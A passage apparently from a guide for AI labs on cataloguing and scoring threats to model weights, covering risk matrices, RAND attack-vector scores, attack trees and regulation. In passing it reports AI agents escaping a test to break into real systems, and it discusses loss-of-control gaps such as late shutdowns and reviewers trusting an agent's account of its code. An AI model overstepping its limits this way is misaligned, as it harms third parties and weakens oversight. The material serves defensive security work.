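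| A state coerces a researcher who can export weights alone | 2 | 5 | 10 |

The lab would therefore deal with the checkpoint first and the coerced researcher last, but a colleague could reasonably set any of these scores a point higher or lower.

| One score changes | Checkpoint | Assistant | Coerced researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's consequence rises to 4 | 15 | **16** | 10 |
| Checkpoint's likelihood falls to 2 | 10 | **12** | 10 |
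| Coerced researcher's likelihood rises to 3 | **15** | 12 | **15** |

Differences of a point between scorers are normal. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a blog article, cites research by Budescu, Broomell and Po, who found that people understand verbal descriptions of likelihood very differently, even with guidelines on what the words mean. It also cites an analysis by Hubbard in which 75 percent of all answers on a five-point scale were 3 or 4. If a lab's likelihood and consequence scores follow that pattern and are independent of each other, 56 percent of its pairs will have a product of 9, 12 or 16, and a one-point difference in a score will often decide which pair ranks higher.

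A team can reduce the problem by defining each number, such as "3 means a 1 to 5 percent chance within a year". It should also record a reason for each score, so that a colleague who disagrees can argue about the reason instead of the number.

### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Multiplying the scores treats a likelihood of 4 as twice a likelihood of 2, which is rarely what the team means. The UK's National Risk Register, for example, uses five likelihood bands: under 0.2 percent, 0.2 to 1, 1 to 5, 5 to 25, and over 25 percent. Suppose the lab uses these as yearly chances and makes each level of consequence ten times as costly as the one below, so that a 3 costs $10 million and a 5 costs $1 billion. It can then calculate

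*expected yearly loss = yearly probability × loss*

| Pair | Product of scores | Yearly probability | Loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 15 | 2.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Assistant | 12 | 12.5% | $10 million | $1.25 million |
| Coerced researcher | 10 | 0.5% | $1 billion | $5 million |

Multiplying the scores ranks the assistant above the coerced researcher, although the expected loss from the coerced researcher is four times as large.

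*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that such reversals are a general weakness of risk matrices, which turn a likelihood rating and a severity rating into a priority. When the frequent risks are mild and the rare ones severe, a matrix can lead to decisions worse than random. An AI lab's catalogue is likely to have this pattern, because small leaks happen often and thefts of frontier weights are rare and very damaging.

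Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 percent. This is partly because very different risks end up in the same cell. With the bands above, likelihoods within a cell can differ by a factor of five and losses by a factor of ten, so two risks in the same cell can differ by a factor of up to 50.

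He also objects that ratings depend on subjective judgement, so two users may rank the same risks in opposite orders. His last criticism is that the categories are a poor basis for deciding how to spend money on controls. Deleting old checkpoints might take an afternoon, while dividing a lab's research into compartments might take a year, but the cell doesn't show how long either would take.

### Replies to the criticism

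Many organisations kept using matrices anyway. JPT, a petroleum engineering journal, describes a search that found 407 papers on risk matrices since 2000, 68 of which promoted them as best practice and demonstrated one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), which agrees with Cox, says matrices are attractive because they are simple, their traffic-light colours are easy to read, and they work with little or no data. An AI lab has very little data on weight theft, which is a good reason to accept rough inputs but doesn't justify multiplying ranks as if they were quantities.

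Better labels may fix some of the problem. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 participants in total. In the first, members of the British public read about imaginary flood risks in one of three matrix designs or a short text, then answered questions, some of which asked them to compare risks. The matrices were not always better than the text. But when the scales were nonlinear, people understood a matrix better if its labels grew at the same rate as the risk, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5.

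These labels would also correct the ranking in the example. With likelihoods of 5, 25 and 125 and consequences of 100 and 10,000, the products are 250,000 for the checkpoint, 50,000 for the coerced researcher and 12,500 for the assistant, which is the same order as the expected losses. The experiments tested only whether people understood the risks, so it remains untested there whether a security team that uses such labels suffers fewer thefts.

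The more thorough response to the grid's problems is to replace it with direct estimates of probabilities and losses. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a well-known method of this kind, splits risk into how often losses occur and how large they are. A lab can combine these estimates across entries and later compare them with what happened, which it can't do with grid scores.

Quantitative estimates can look more exact than they are, so the team should write down ranges. If the yearly chance of a coerced researcher is between 0.1 and 2 percent, the expected loss is between $1 million and $20 million. The assistant's likelihood band gives a range of $0.5 million to $2.5 million. The ranges overlap slightly, so the coerced researcher probably deserves attention first, but the team can't be sure.

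Expected loss also leaves out harm to people outside the lab, and an average of $5 million a year sounds manageable even though the lab could never take stolen weights back. A lab should therefore also cap the yearly chance of losing frontier weights, whatever the expected cost. ISO/IEC allows this because it has each organisation judge risks against criteria based on its own objectives.

A matrix with well-defined labels is good enough for a first sort of several hundred entries. The few dozen entries that could lead to the loss of model weights or of the best insights are worth scoring with probabilities.

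### RAND's feasibility scores

RAND's 2024 study scores attacks by likelihood alone. It has no consequence scale because every vector on its list leads towards the same asset, the weights. Each score estimates the chance that a single operation by a given class of attacker succeeds. A score of 1 means up to 20 percent, 2 means 20 to 40, 3 means 40 to 60, 4 means 60 to 80, and 5 means more than 80 percent.

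The experts had to consider whether the victim had the weakness, whether the attacker could exploit it, and whether the attacker would do so despite the cost and risk. An attack counted as a success if it directly helped the attacker reach the weights, even if further steps remained.

The table lists ten of the 38 vectors scored in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. The last column applies RAND's rule that a control against a vector belongs at the lowest security level whose attacker class scores above 1.

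| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Controls start at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Less secure copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Compromised third-party code | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
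| Model distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | SL3 |
| Candidate placement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
| Model extraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

Under the rule, controls begin at SL1 for 10 of the 38 attack vectors, at SL2 for 5, at SL3 for 14, at SL4 for 8 and at SL5 for 1. The move from SL2 to SL3 therefore adds the most new kinds of attack for a lab to defend against. RAND used the rule as a starting point, then adjusted the levels with its experts, partly to provide several layers of defence in case one fails.

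A lab can't copy the scores into its own likelihood column, for several reasons:

- **The victim.** RAND assumed an average technology company with SL1 defences. If an attack targets a specific defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the scores assume that the victim has it. A lab with stronger controls should expect lower scores for many vectors.
- **The attacker.** Each score describes the most capable member of the class. The 4 for bribery at OC3 doesn't mean that every criminal group is good at bribing researchers.
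- **The number of attempts.** A score of 1 can still mean a real danger. If ten attackers each have a 10 percent chance and act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 percent.
- **The chance of an attempt.** The scores start from an operation that is already under way. If a lab thinks there is a 2 percent chance that a criminal group will try to bribe its staff this year, and a 70 percent chance that such an attempt works, the yearly likelihood is 1.4 percent.

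The scores are also rough averages of opinion. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and RAND found that they agreed much more about the three weaker classes than about OC4 and OC5. RAND gives several reasons the scores may be too low, including that many advanced attacks never become public.

The 2026 scores for algorithmic insights need a separate column. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built them from experts' yes-or-no answers, so a 4 reflects how widely the experts considered an attack feasible, not a 60 to 80 percent chance of success.

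The study compared the experts' judgements of how well attacks could be mitigated with what attackers could do. The resulting "gap scores" showed where a security level was too weak or too strong. A lab can check the controls for its own entries in the same way. If bribery has a feasibility score of 4 and the lab rates its defences against it at 2, the gap deserves attention even if another entry has a higher feasibility score and strong defences.

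### Many small risks and long attacks

Scoring pairs one at a time hides how they add up. Suppose a lab has 20 independent pairs, each with a 2 percent chance of leading to a theft this year. Each seems tolerable, but the chance that at least one succeeds is

*1 − (1 − 0.02)²⁰ = 33%*

If 60 threat-vulnerability pairs each carry an independent 2 percent chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft is 70 percent. A manager who accepts each pair separately because 2 percent is low has accepted the total risk without assessing it. In practice, pairs often share a cause, such as the same badly configured login system, which usually lowers the chance of at least one theft but makes several thefts at once more likely.

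The lab can also use the total to decide which controls are worth buying. If it completely fixes five of the 20 pairs, the total falls from 33 percent to 26 percent. If it instead installs one control that halves the likelihood of all 20, such as a strict limit on outgoing data, the total falls to 18 percent. A team that works down a ranked list may never consider the shared control, because it doesn't fully fix any single entry.

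Attacks that need several steps cause the opposite error. A list of single pairs can make each step look dangerous although few attackers would complete them all. For three steps *A*, *B* and *C*, the chance of completing the attack is

*P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)*

The words "given A" matter because success at one step can make the next one easier. An intruder who has stolen an administrator's login can probably read the files with little trouble. The table uses invented figures to compare an outside group with a disloyal researcher.

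| Step | Outside group | Researcher with access |
|---|---|---|
| Get a working login | 30% | 100% |
| Find the weights | 50% | 100% |
| Get permission to read them | 20% | 80% |
| Send them out unnoticed | 20% | 50% |
| **All four steps** | **0.6%** | **40%** |

A researcher who turns against the lab already has a login, knows where the weights are, and may know which transfers set off an alarm, so four numbers change at once. A catalogue that scores "weak alarm on downloads" only once, for an outsider, will underestimate the risk from an insider.

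The number of attempts matters too. Ten outside attempts a year give a 5.8 percent chance of a theft. In the earlier example, the chance that at least one of the 20 people with access was willing to steal was 9.5 percent. Multiplying that by the researcher's 40 percent chance of success gives 3.8 percent. The two risks are therefore similar, although a single attempt by the researcher is far more likely to work than a single outside attempt.

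| Control added | Outside group, per attempt | Researcher, per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 40% |
| Login keys that resist phishing; halve the outsiders' first step | 0.3% | 40% |
| Stricter output limit; halves the last step for both | 0.3% | 20% |
| Second approver; cuts the third step to 5% for outsiders and 10% for the researcher | 0.15% | 5% |

In this example, the second approver is the best choice unless it costs far more than the others. The login keys don't protect against the researcher. ISO/IEC warns that treating one risk can create another, so the team should also check what new risk a control brings before buying it. For the second approver, the new risk is the emergency route, which needs its own score.

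A team shouldn't fill in such a table by multiplying RAND's feasibility scores. RAND's experts already accounted for whether the attacker could carry out the earlier attacks that a vector depends on, so multiplying the scores would count the same difficulty twice. RAND also says that scoring vectors in isolation doesn't capture an attacker's ability to combine them creatively. For its most valuable assets, a lab should write a few complete risk scenarios and estimate each step from its own systems.

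### Why the scores go out of date

RAND's scores date from 2024, and RAND warned that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially. An asterisk in its table marks seven vectors that could change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and all five attacks specific to AI. Distillation's score of only 2 for OC3 already looks doubtful. If Anthropic's allegations against three Chinese labs are true, commercial rivals can at least collect a model's answers on a large scale. It is unclear how much of the models' ability the labs managed to copy.

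The larger change affects the attacker classes, which RAND defined by people, time, budget and existing access. In 2026, tests by the UK AI Security Institute showed AI models completing long simulated attacks that would once have required skilled people. If a model can do part of a team's work, an individual with $10,000 may be able to run an operation that RAND would have expected only from a criminal group.

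A simulated network may lack the alarms and watchful staff of a real one, so the test results don't translate directly into new scores. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 attacked real systems. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, and nobody knows yet whether attackers or defenders gain more.

Until better evidence exists, a lab can test how much its plans depend on the old classes by giving each attacker the next class's score for digital attacks. An amateur's score for finding individual zero-days then rises from 1 to 2, and the controls move from SL2 to SL1. The controls for flaws in the access control system's code, which score 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, move from SL3 to SL2. Scores for bribery and armed break-ins should stay the same, because a model that writes attack code doesn't give an amateur money or an armed team. Any control that the lab had planned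 to postpone is worth reconsidering if it moves down a level in this test.

ISO/IEC describes two review cycles but does not give their intervals in months. A major change can also start the longer cycle. The intervals below are suggestions for a frontier lab, where new models may appear several times a year.

| When | What to rescore |
|---|---|
| Every three months | Digital and AI-specific attacks on weights, insights and credentials |
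| Every year | Every entry, including consequences |
| A new model or an independent test shows a jump in hacking ability | Digital attacks, starting with the weakest attacker classes |
| The lab, a supplier or a competitor has an incident | Every entry with the same weakness |
| A control changes or fails a test | Every entry that relies on it |
| The weights move to a new place, or more people get access | Every entry for those weights |
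| A new model is much more capable than the last | The consequence scores for its weights |

The team should record the old score next to the new one, with the date and the reason for the change. If a likelihood rises from 3 to 4 and nobody can name a new tool, incident or failed control, the threat may be unchanged and the second scorer may be more pessimistic than the first. Having two people score the most important entries separately shows how large such differences are. If their scores regularly differ by a point, a one-point change from last quarter is weak evidence that the threat has changed.

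## Testing what the catalogue leaves out

A threat missing from the catalogue gets no score, control or review date. A team can estimate how many threats it has missed and search where gaps are most likely.

### Three meanings of "complete"

A manager who asks whether the catalogue is complete could mean three different things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What the team would have to show | Can it? |
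|---|---|---|
| We considered every pair on our lists | A recorded decision for every threat and weakness | Yes |
| We listed every known attack | A comparison with named sources on a given date | Only for those sources |
| We listed every possible attack | That nobody will ever think of another | No |

The team can support the claim about pairs mostly by keeping records. The merged ISO and BSI lists produce 3,872 pairs for each asset, but the team doesn't have to write an explanation for each one. If it finds 15 of the 44 threats relevant, it can give one reason for excluding each of the other 29, then mark the remaining 1,320 pairs yes or no. A colleague can check a sample in an afternoon. The record would show that the team was thorough even if the lists were poor.

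A catalogue of "every known attack" can include only the attacks its compilers know about. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they were aware of had never become public. Skilled intruders tend to stay in a system for years before anyone finds them, and some states have used new kinds of attack years or decades before others discovered them. A lab can therefore claim only something like "we have an entry for every vector in these two studies, as of October 2026".

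Neither RAND study claims to list every attack. RAND calls its 38 vectors "not exhaustive", assumes security experts don't yet know of some others, and expects new ones to develop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the same of their 44, because attackers keep inventing techniques and because changes in AI and in how labs work create new weaknesses. They asked their experts and attendees of the Frontier Model Forum to look for missing or redundant vectors, and still describe the result as a starting point.

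The two lists also differ more than their totals show. Going by the names, about 30 vectors appear in both, 14 only in the 2026 list and eight only in the 2024 list. Model distillation is one of those eight, so a lab that replaced the 2024 list with the 2026 list would lose that entry and should merge the two instead.

### Why people overlook missing entries

Asking a colleague "does anything seem to be missing?" is a weak test. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people judge a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. One group of mechanics saw a full tree for a car that won't start, with seven main branches including the battery, the fuel system and "all other problems". They imagined 100 cases and divided them among the branches. Another group saw the tree with three main branches removed.

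The mechanics should have moved the cases that belonged to the missing branches to "all other problems", but that category grew only about half as much as it should have. If the missing branches normally accounted for 40 cases, for example, "other" would have gained about 20, and the mechanics would have spread the rest over the branches they could see. College students were also insensitive to the omissions. People also thought a cause was more important when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one.

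The mechanics were experienced and were judging a familiar machine. Security staff at an AI lab have seen many stolen passwords but probably no theft of frontier weights, so there is little reason to expect them to do better than the mechanics. Splitting a branch can also distort a reader's priorities. RAND's 2024 list has seven vectors for physical break-ins and none for drawing secrets out of a researcher in conversation, so a reader could easily conclude that physical security deserves most of the budget.

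Working through a checklist systematically doesn't solve the problem. In Microsoft's STRIDE method, an analyst draws how data moves through a system, then checks each part of the drawing for up to six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. This resembles pairing, since the analyst works through a grid. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015) observed 57 master's students using STRIDE in a university course, across three years of the course. In the first two years, ten teams analysed an online newspaper publishing system with about 50 pages of documentation. In the third year, students analysed a similar system that already had some security controls.

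Scandariato and colleagues concluded that STRIDE is fairly easy to learn but time-consuming, and that many threats go undetected. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) describes similar results from other work on the method. Professionals would presumably miss fewer threats than students, but the students analysed a fully documented publishing system, which is much simpler than a frontier lab. To count the threats that the students overlooked, the researchers needed a reference list of correct answers, which no lab has for its own systems.

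### How much a catalogue helps

The best evidence for using a catalogue comes from air-traffic management. De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls*, found that people without security expertise who had a catalogue identified threats and controls of the same quality as security experts without one. The non-experts worried mostly about finding their way around the catalogue. The experts valued it for its common vocabulary and as a check that they had forgotten nothing.

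This is encouraging for a lab, because the researchers who know how a training cluster works are rarely security specialists. But the groups in these studies were small. In one experiment, 15 professionals from Italian air-traffic companies spent two days analysing a remotely operated control tower. The statistical tests were inconclusive on whether non-experts with a catalogue did as well as experts without one. Security experts with a catalogue did better than those without, although that compares only four people with five.

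Some participants used an older BSI catalogue with 621 threats and about 2,500 pages. A participant who had no catalogue watched colleagues get lost in it and keep returning to the same two or three entries. Others used an air-traffic catalogue with 32 threats. Students in a related experiment found the shorter catalogue more useful, but their results were not measurably better.

The assessors in these experiments rated how specific and significant the threats were, not what share of all threats the participants had found. A lab therefore can't cite the experiments as evidence that a catalogue makes an analysis complete. AI labs also have no equivalent of the air-traffic catalogue, which experts in that field had written for its systems. Given these findings, it would be sensible for security experts to list the threats they can think of before opening the catalogue. This keeps the catalogue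 from limiting their ideas and makes the next test possible.

### Estimating how many threats are missing

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and catching another batch. If half the second batch carries marks, the first catch was probably about half the fish in the lake. This method, called capture–recapture, also works for threats if two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 40 threats, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The estimated total is

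*40 × 30 / 20 = 60*

Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different threats, so they have probably missed about ten.

Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance alone gives the estimate a range of about 50 to 70 threats, so the teams may have missed anywhere from none to 20. The result also depends on what counts as the same threat. If one team writes "a spy befriends a researcher" and the other writes "staff talk about secret work at conferences", a referee has to decide whether they match. If a strict referee accepts only 15 matches instead of 20, the estimated total rises to 80 and the number missed to 25. The teams should agree on a matching rule before they see each other's lists.

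A larger problem is that some threats are harder to think of than others. Both teams will find the stolen password but may miss the same obscure weakness in a supplier's hardware. The large overlap is then falsely reassuring, and the estimate is too low.

Sharing a catalogue makes this much worse. Suppose there are really 100 threats, and both teams start from a catalogue that lists 40 of them. Each team finds 36 of those 40 but only six of the other 60. On average, their lists will have about 33 threats in common, and the formula gives

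*42 × 42 / 33 ≈ 53*

The teams have found 51 threats between them, so they conclude that they have missed about two. In fact they have missed 49.

RAND's two lists show the same effect. They contain 38 and 44 vectors, with about 30 in common, so the formula gives an estimated total of 56. The two studies would have found 52 of these, leaving four undiscovered. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues started from the 2024 list and kept most of it, so the overlap reflects their agreement with the earlier study and is not evidence that so few vectors remain. The two studies also cover different assets.

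To get a useful estimate, one team can work from the catalogue while the other starts with a list of attackers and a diagram of the lab's systems. The teams shouldn't have trained together or discussed the exercise. Teams that ask the same AI model for ideas also share a source, and two runs of one model are even less independent. Most remaining mistakes make the estimate too low, so a lab should read "about ten missing" as "probably at least ten".

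### Checking the list against past incidents

A quicker test is to take real incidents and ask whether the catalogue would have covered them. Someone who didn't write the catalogue should do this:

1. Break each incident into steps.
2. For each step, look for an entry whose weakness, once fixed, would have stopped the step or revealed it.
3. Reject entries that are too broad to lead to a fix. "Abuse of rights" fits almost any insider case.
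4. Write a new entry for each step that has none.

The table applies this to the imaginary lab's 17 complete entries for weights, data, staff, leavers and agents.

*Author's own classification*

| Incident | Step | Is there an entry? | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding at Google | Uploads designs to a private account | Yes | – |
| Ding at Google | A colleague scans his badge while he is abroad | No | Door records that nobody compares with travel or logins |
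| Mercor | Criminals enter through an open-source tool | Yes | – |
| Mercor | Stolen files may describe customers' secret projects | No | Instructions to contractors that reveal methods |
| xAI (alleged) | An engineer copies files days before resigning | Partly | Fast copying, as well as a few pages at a time |
| Distillation of Claude (alleged) | Thousands of accounts collect answers | Yes | – |
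| Microsoft, 2023 | A storage token opens far more than intended | No | Sharing links that nobody tests from outside |
| Hugging Face | Agents reach the internet through a package service | Partly | The service as a weakness in its own row |
| Hugging Face | Agents break into another company | No | Outsiders' systems as assets |
| Hugging Face | Staff investigate an alarm and let the tests continue | No | Unclear authority to stop a run |

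The entries fully cover three of the ten steps, partly cover two and miss five. A real catalogue, with hundreds of entries, should do much better. But the three successes are weak evidence, and less informative than the misses, because each comes from a case that had already influenced the entry.

A lab can avoid this circularity by holding back some incidents. It might write its catalogue using cases up to the end of 2025 and test it on cases from 2026. Suppose the entries cover 18 of 20 attack steps in the new cases. If the steps are independent, the true coverage rate for incidents of this kind could be anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent. Steps from the same attack are related, so the real uncertainty is larger.

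Checking the catalogue against known incidents is a good way to find gaps, but it can't show that none remain. Even a perfect result would apply only to attacks that became public, and careful intelligence services are less likely to be exposed than clumsy thieves. The lab should also include its own near misses in the check, such as a researcher almost sharing the wrong folder, since other companies' near misses rarely reach the press.

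Controls can also reveal missing entries. In RAND's 2026 study, the six new vectors emerged because experts asked for defences that had no counterpart in the earlier work on weights. A lab can do this deliberately by trying to match each of its controls to a catalogue entry. If the office has privacy film on its windows but the catalogue has no entry for someone photographing a screen from outside, either the film is unnecessary or an entry is missing.

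### Attack trees

An attack tree shows how separate weaknesses combine into a route to the weights, which a list of pairs doesn't. It starts with the attacker's goal and divides it into steps, with alternatives for each step. To steal weights over a network, a thief might need to do all of these:

- **Read the files** by using a stolen login, a former contractor's key, a bribed researcher or malicious code in an open-source package.
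- **Make the transfer small enough** by cutting the precision of the weights or taking only part of them.
- **Avoid the alarm** by switching it off, staying below its threshold or copying during a planned transfer.

The nine alternatives allow up to 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 routes. Deleting the former contractor's key closes six of them, and preventing anyone from switching off the alarm closes eight. The tree shows which controls affect many attacks at once, although the likelihood of each route still has to be estimated separately. It also makes hidden assumptions easier to spot. A reader may notice that the tree has no branch for carrying a drive out of the building, which would avoid the network alarm.

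An attack–defence tree adds the lab's controls, and then the attacker's ways around them. *Using Attack-Defense Trees to Analyze Threats and Countermeasures in an ATM* uses the method to capture the most dangerous multi-stage attacks on cash machines. Cash machines, like AI data centres, combine valuable contents, software and physical access, so the comparison is fairly close. But unlike a cash machine, which has a fixed design, a lab's research cluster may change every week, and each change can make part of the tree wrong.

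The number of routes through a tree grows quickly. With ten alternatives for each of the three steps, the tree would have 30 alternatives and 1,000 possible routes. The warning from Fischhoff's mechanics applies here too, because a tidy tree doesn't make a missing branch any easier to see.

### Attacker scenarios

A scenario starts with one attacker and follows what they would do. The team might take the role of an intelligence service that has a year, $10 million and a researcher's home address. The team can change its plan when a control blocks it, whereas the entries in a spreadsheet stay fixed. It may find that the easiest way past two-person authorisation is to wait for a holiday, when one manager covers for both approvers.

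Some evidence suggests that considering risk early changes which threats a team finds. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, an industrial case study, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) compared a technique that considers risk first with one that leaves it until last. The risk-first group found twice as many high-priority threats as the risk-last group, described attacks in detail and discussed whether they were feasible. The risk-last group found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. The two techniques did not differ in productivity or in how soon the groups found the high-priority threats.

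This gives AI labs another reason to use scenarios alongside pairing. The study examined one industrial case that did not involve model theft, so a lab shouldn't expect exactly twice as many serious threats.

### What systems-theoretic analysis finds

Analysts use pairs and attack trees to find weaknesses that somebody could exploit. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, also covers harm that occurs when every part works as designed. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, then draws who controls what and what information each controller receives. For each command, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if someone fails to give it, gives it wrongly, gives it too early or too late, or ends it at the wrong time.

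Suppose a thief needs 14 hours to send out a compressed part of the weights. An alarm goes off after two hours, and an analyst reads it seven hours later, at the start of the working day. Cutting the connection might ruin a training run, so the analyst asks the head of research for permission, which arrives after another six hours. By then 15 hours have passed and the thief has finished. The alarm worked, the analyst read it and the head of research made the right decision. A catalogue might list all three as existing controls but leave out that the analyst can't cut the connection without permission.

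Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary frontier lab that uses an AI coding agent. They based the lab on public documents. In one of their findings, which closely resembles the example, the safety team orders a shutdown too late because the decision procedure is slow or the warning is delayed.

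Several of their other findings would be hard to express as a threat joined to a weakness:

- Published documents name someone who can expand an AI system's deployment but nobody with the matching power to reduce it.
- They describe tools that enforce access rules but don't say who keeps the rules up to date.
- Exceptions to permissions accumulate while managers remove alarms that never seem to find anything. Each change is reasonable, but together they weaken every control at once.
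- A new model arrives overnight, while the monitoring remains adjusted to the old one.
- A reviewer reads the agent's explanation of its code before checking the code, and then tends to confirm the explanation.

A lab may have these roles without describing them in public, so the findings about published documents don't prove that any lab lacks them. But a security team can turn each finding into a question in minutes, such as who can tighten access to the weights tonight or who last reviewed the exceptions. If nobody knows the answer, the catalogue needs an entry for that gap.

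Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would produce different diagrams and hazards from the same documents, and that a full model of a lab's operations would have been too dense for their purpose. They did not rank the hazards, because they had no data on how often they occur. One of the related methods, which studies how normal variations in work add up, assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it would be a poor way to look for a planted employee.

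They also used language models to suggest possible scenarios and group them. They warn that this can influence which scenarios people consider and doesn't guarantee full coverage, and they describe the results as candidates. They didn't compare the models' suggestions with those of people working alone. A lab can still use AI to produce ideas with little effort if someone checks each one against the real systems, but it shouldn't treat a long list from a model as evidence that little is missing. It also shouldn't paste the list of weaknesses in its most secret systems into an outside service, because a thief could use it.

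### Deciding how much checking is worth the cost

The times below are guesses for a team of three that already knows the lab's systems.

| Method | What it adds | What it tends to miss | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident check | Specific gaps that somebody has already exploited | Attacks that never became public | Two days for ten incidents |
| Two separate searches | New entries and a minimum estimate of what is missing | Threats that both teams overlook | A week for each team |
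| Attack tree | Routes that combine several weaknesses | Branches nobody thought of | Three days for one goal |
| Attacker scenario | Ways around controls | Routine gaps | One day for each scenario |
| STPA | Delays, missing authority and missing feedback | Unknown attack techniques | Two to three weeks for one process |

A lab with little time should begin with the incident check, because it takes about two days and leads directly to new entries. Attack trees are worth the effort for weights and the few most valuable insights, but not for the payroll system. STPA is most useful for processes where a late decision could cause irreversible harm, such as cutting off a suspicious transfer, stopping a group of agents or removing a dismissed employee's access.

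If a second incident check and a new scenario produce only rewordings of existing entries, the team should probably spend the next week fixing known weaknesses instead of checking further. It should also keep some controls that don't depend on having predicted the attack, such as a strict limit on outgoing data.

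## Using the catalogue in audits and regulation

People outside the security team, such as auditors, regulators and large customers, will also want to see the catalogue. Most current rules don't require a lab to have a list of threats, and a lab with a poor list could comply with several of these rules.

### What an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate shows

To earn an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a lab must choose a method for assessing risks, apply it, give each risk an owner and decide how to treat it. It must also compare its controls with the 93 in the standard's Annex A and write a "statement of applicability", which gives a reason for each control it includes or leaves out. An auditor from a certification body reads the documents, interviews staff and tests a sample. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit in each year between full audits.

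An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is decent evidence that a lab assesses its risks regularly and that an outsider has looked at how it does so, but much weaker evidence that the lab's catalogue is any good. The lab chooses the scope, which might include the public API and the office laptops but not the research cluster where old checkpoints are stored. The lab also decides how much risk to accept, so it can record that a foreign intelligence service could copy the weights, have an executive accept that risk, and still pass. The certificate doesn't correspond to any of RAND's security levels, because the standard doesn't specify which attackers a company must be able to stop.

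Anthropic and OpenAI both list ISO/IEC 27001 among the certifications on their trust pages. A customer who relies on either certificate should read its scope and then ask for the statement of applicability. The Frontier Model Forum recommends independent audits even where no rule requires them, partly because they can reveal gaps.

### What the laws and codes require

The table shows the position in October 2026.

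| Rule | A list of threats? | A level of protection? | Particular controls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 (voluntary) | The lab's own risk assessment | The lab decides | A reason for leaving out any control in Annex A |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | The types of attacker to stop | The provider sets a "Security Goal" | Yes, or others that achieve the same aims |
| California SB 53 | No | No | No; the lab describes its own |
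| New York RAISE Act | No | No | No; the lab describes its own |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | No | No, but an auditor checks compliance |
| US defence authorization act for 2026 | Names kinds of risk for the Pentagon to cover | Stricter where the risk is greater | Left to the Pentagon and its contracts |

The EU code works most like a catalogue. Providers of the most capable models can follow it to comply with the EU's AI Act, though the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they may demonstrate compliance by other means. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026.

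Under the code, a provider sets a Security Goal that states which attackers its security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and takes its models' capabilities into account. The security measures depend on this goal and, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), include preventing unauthorised network access, protecting unreleased model weights and protecting against insiders. A lab that records an attacker class in each catalogue entry can filter for the attackers in its goal and see which entries still lack a working control.

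The code also requires a provider to keep a written framework for managing severe risks. According to Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces this part of the code, each update to the framework needs a log entry with a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. The provider could record changes to the catalogue in the same log.

The three American state laws have substantially the same core requirements, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that covers, among other topics, the security of model weights. California's law is already in force, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, but its framework requirement starts in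 2028.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ operations to describe how they secure "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". This covers insiders, but the act sets no minimum defence against them. It also doesn't define "unreleased". A lab would be wise to include every model whose weights outsiders can't download, since a narrower reading could exclude the models it sells through its API. Training data and algorithmic insights aren't among the act's ten framework topics.

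The act's incident rules leave another gap. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury or meets another part of the definition. A spy who copies a frontier model and quietly runs it abroad might not trigger a report. A lab shouldn't use this definition to decide when to raise an internal alarm.

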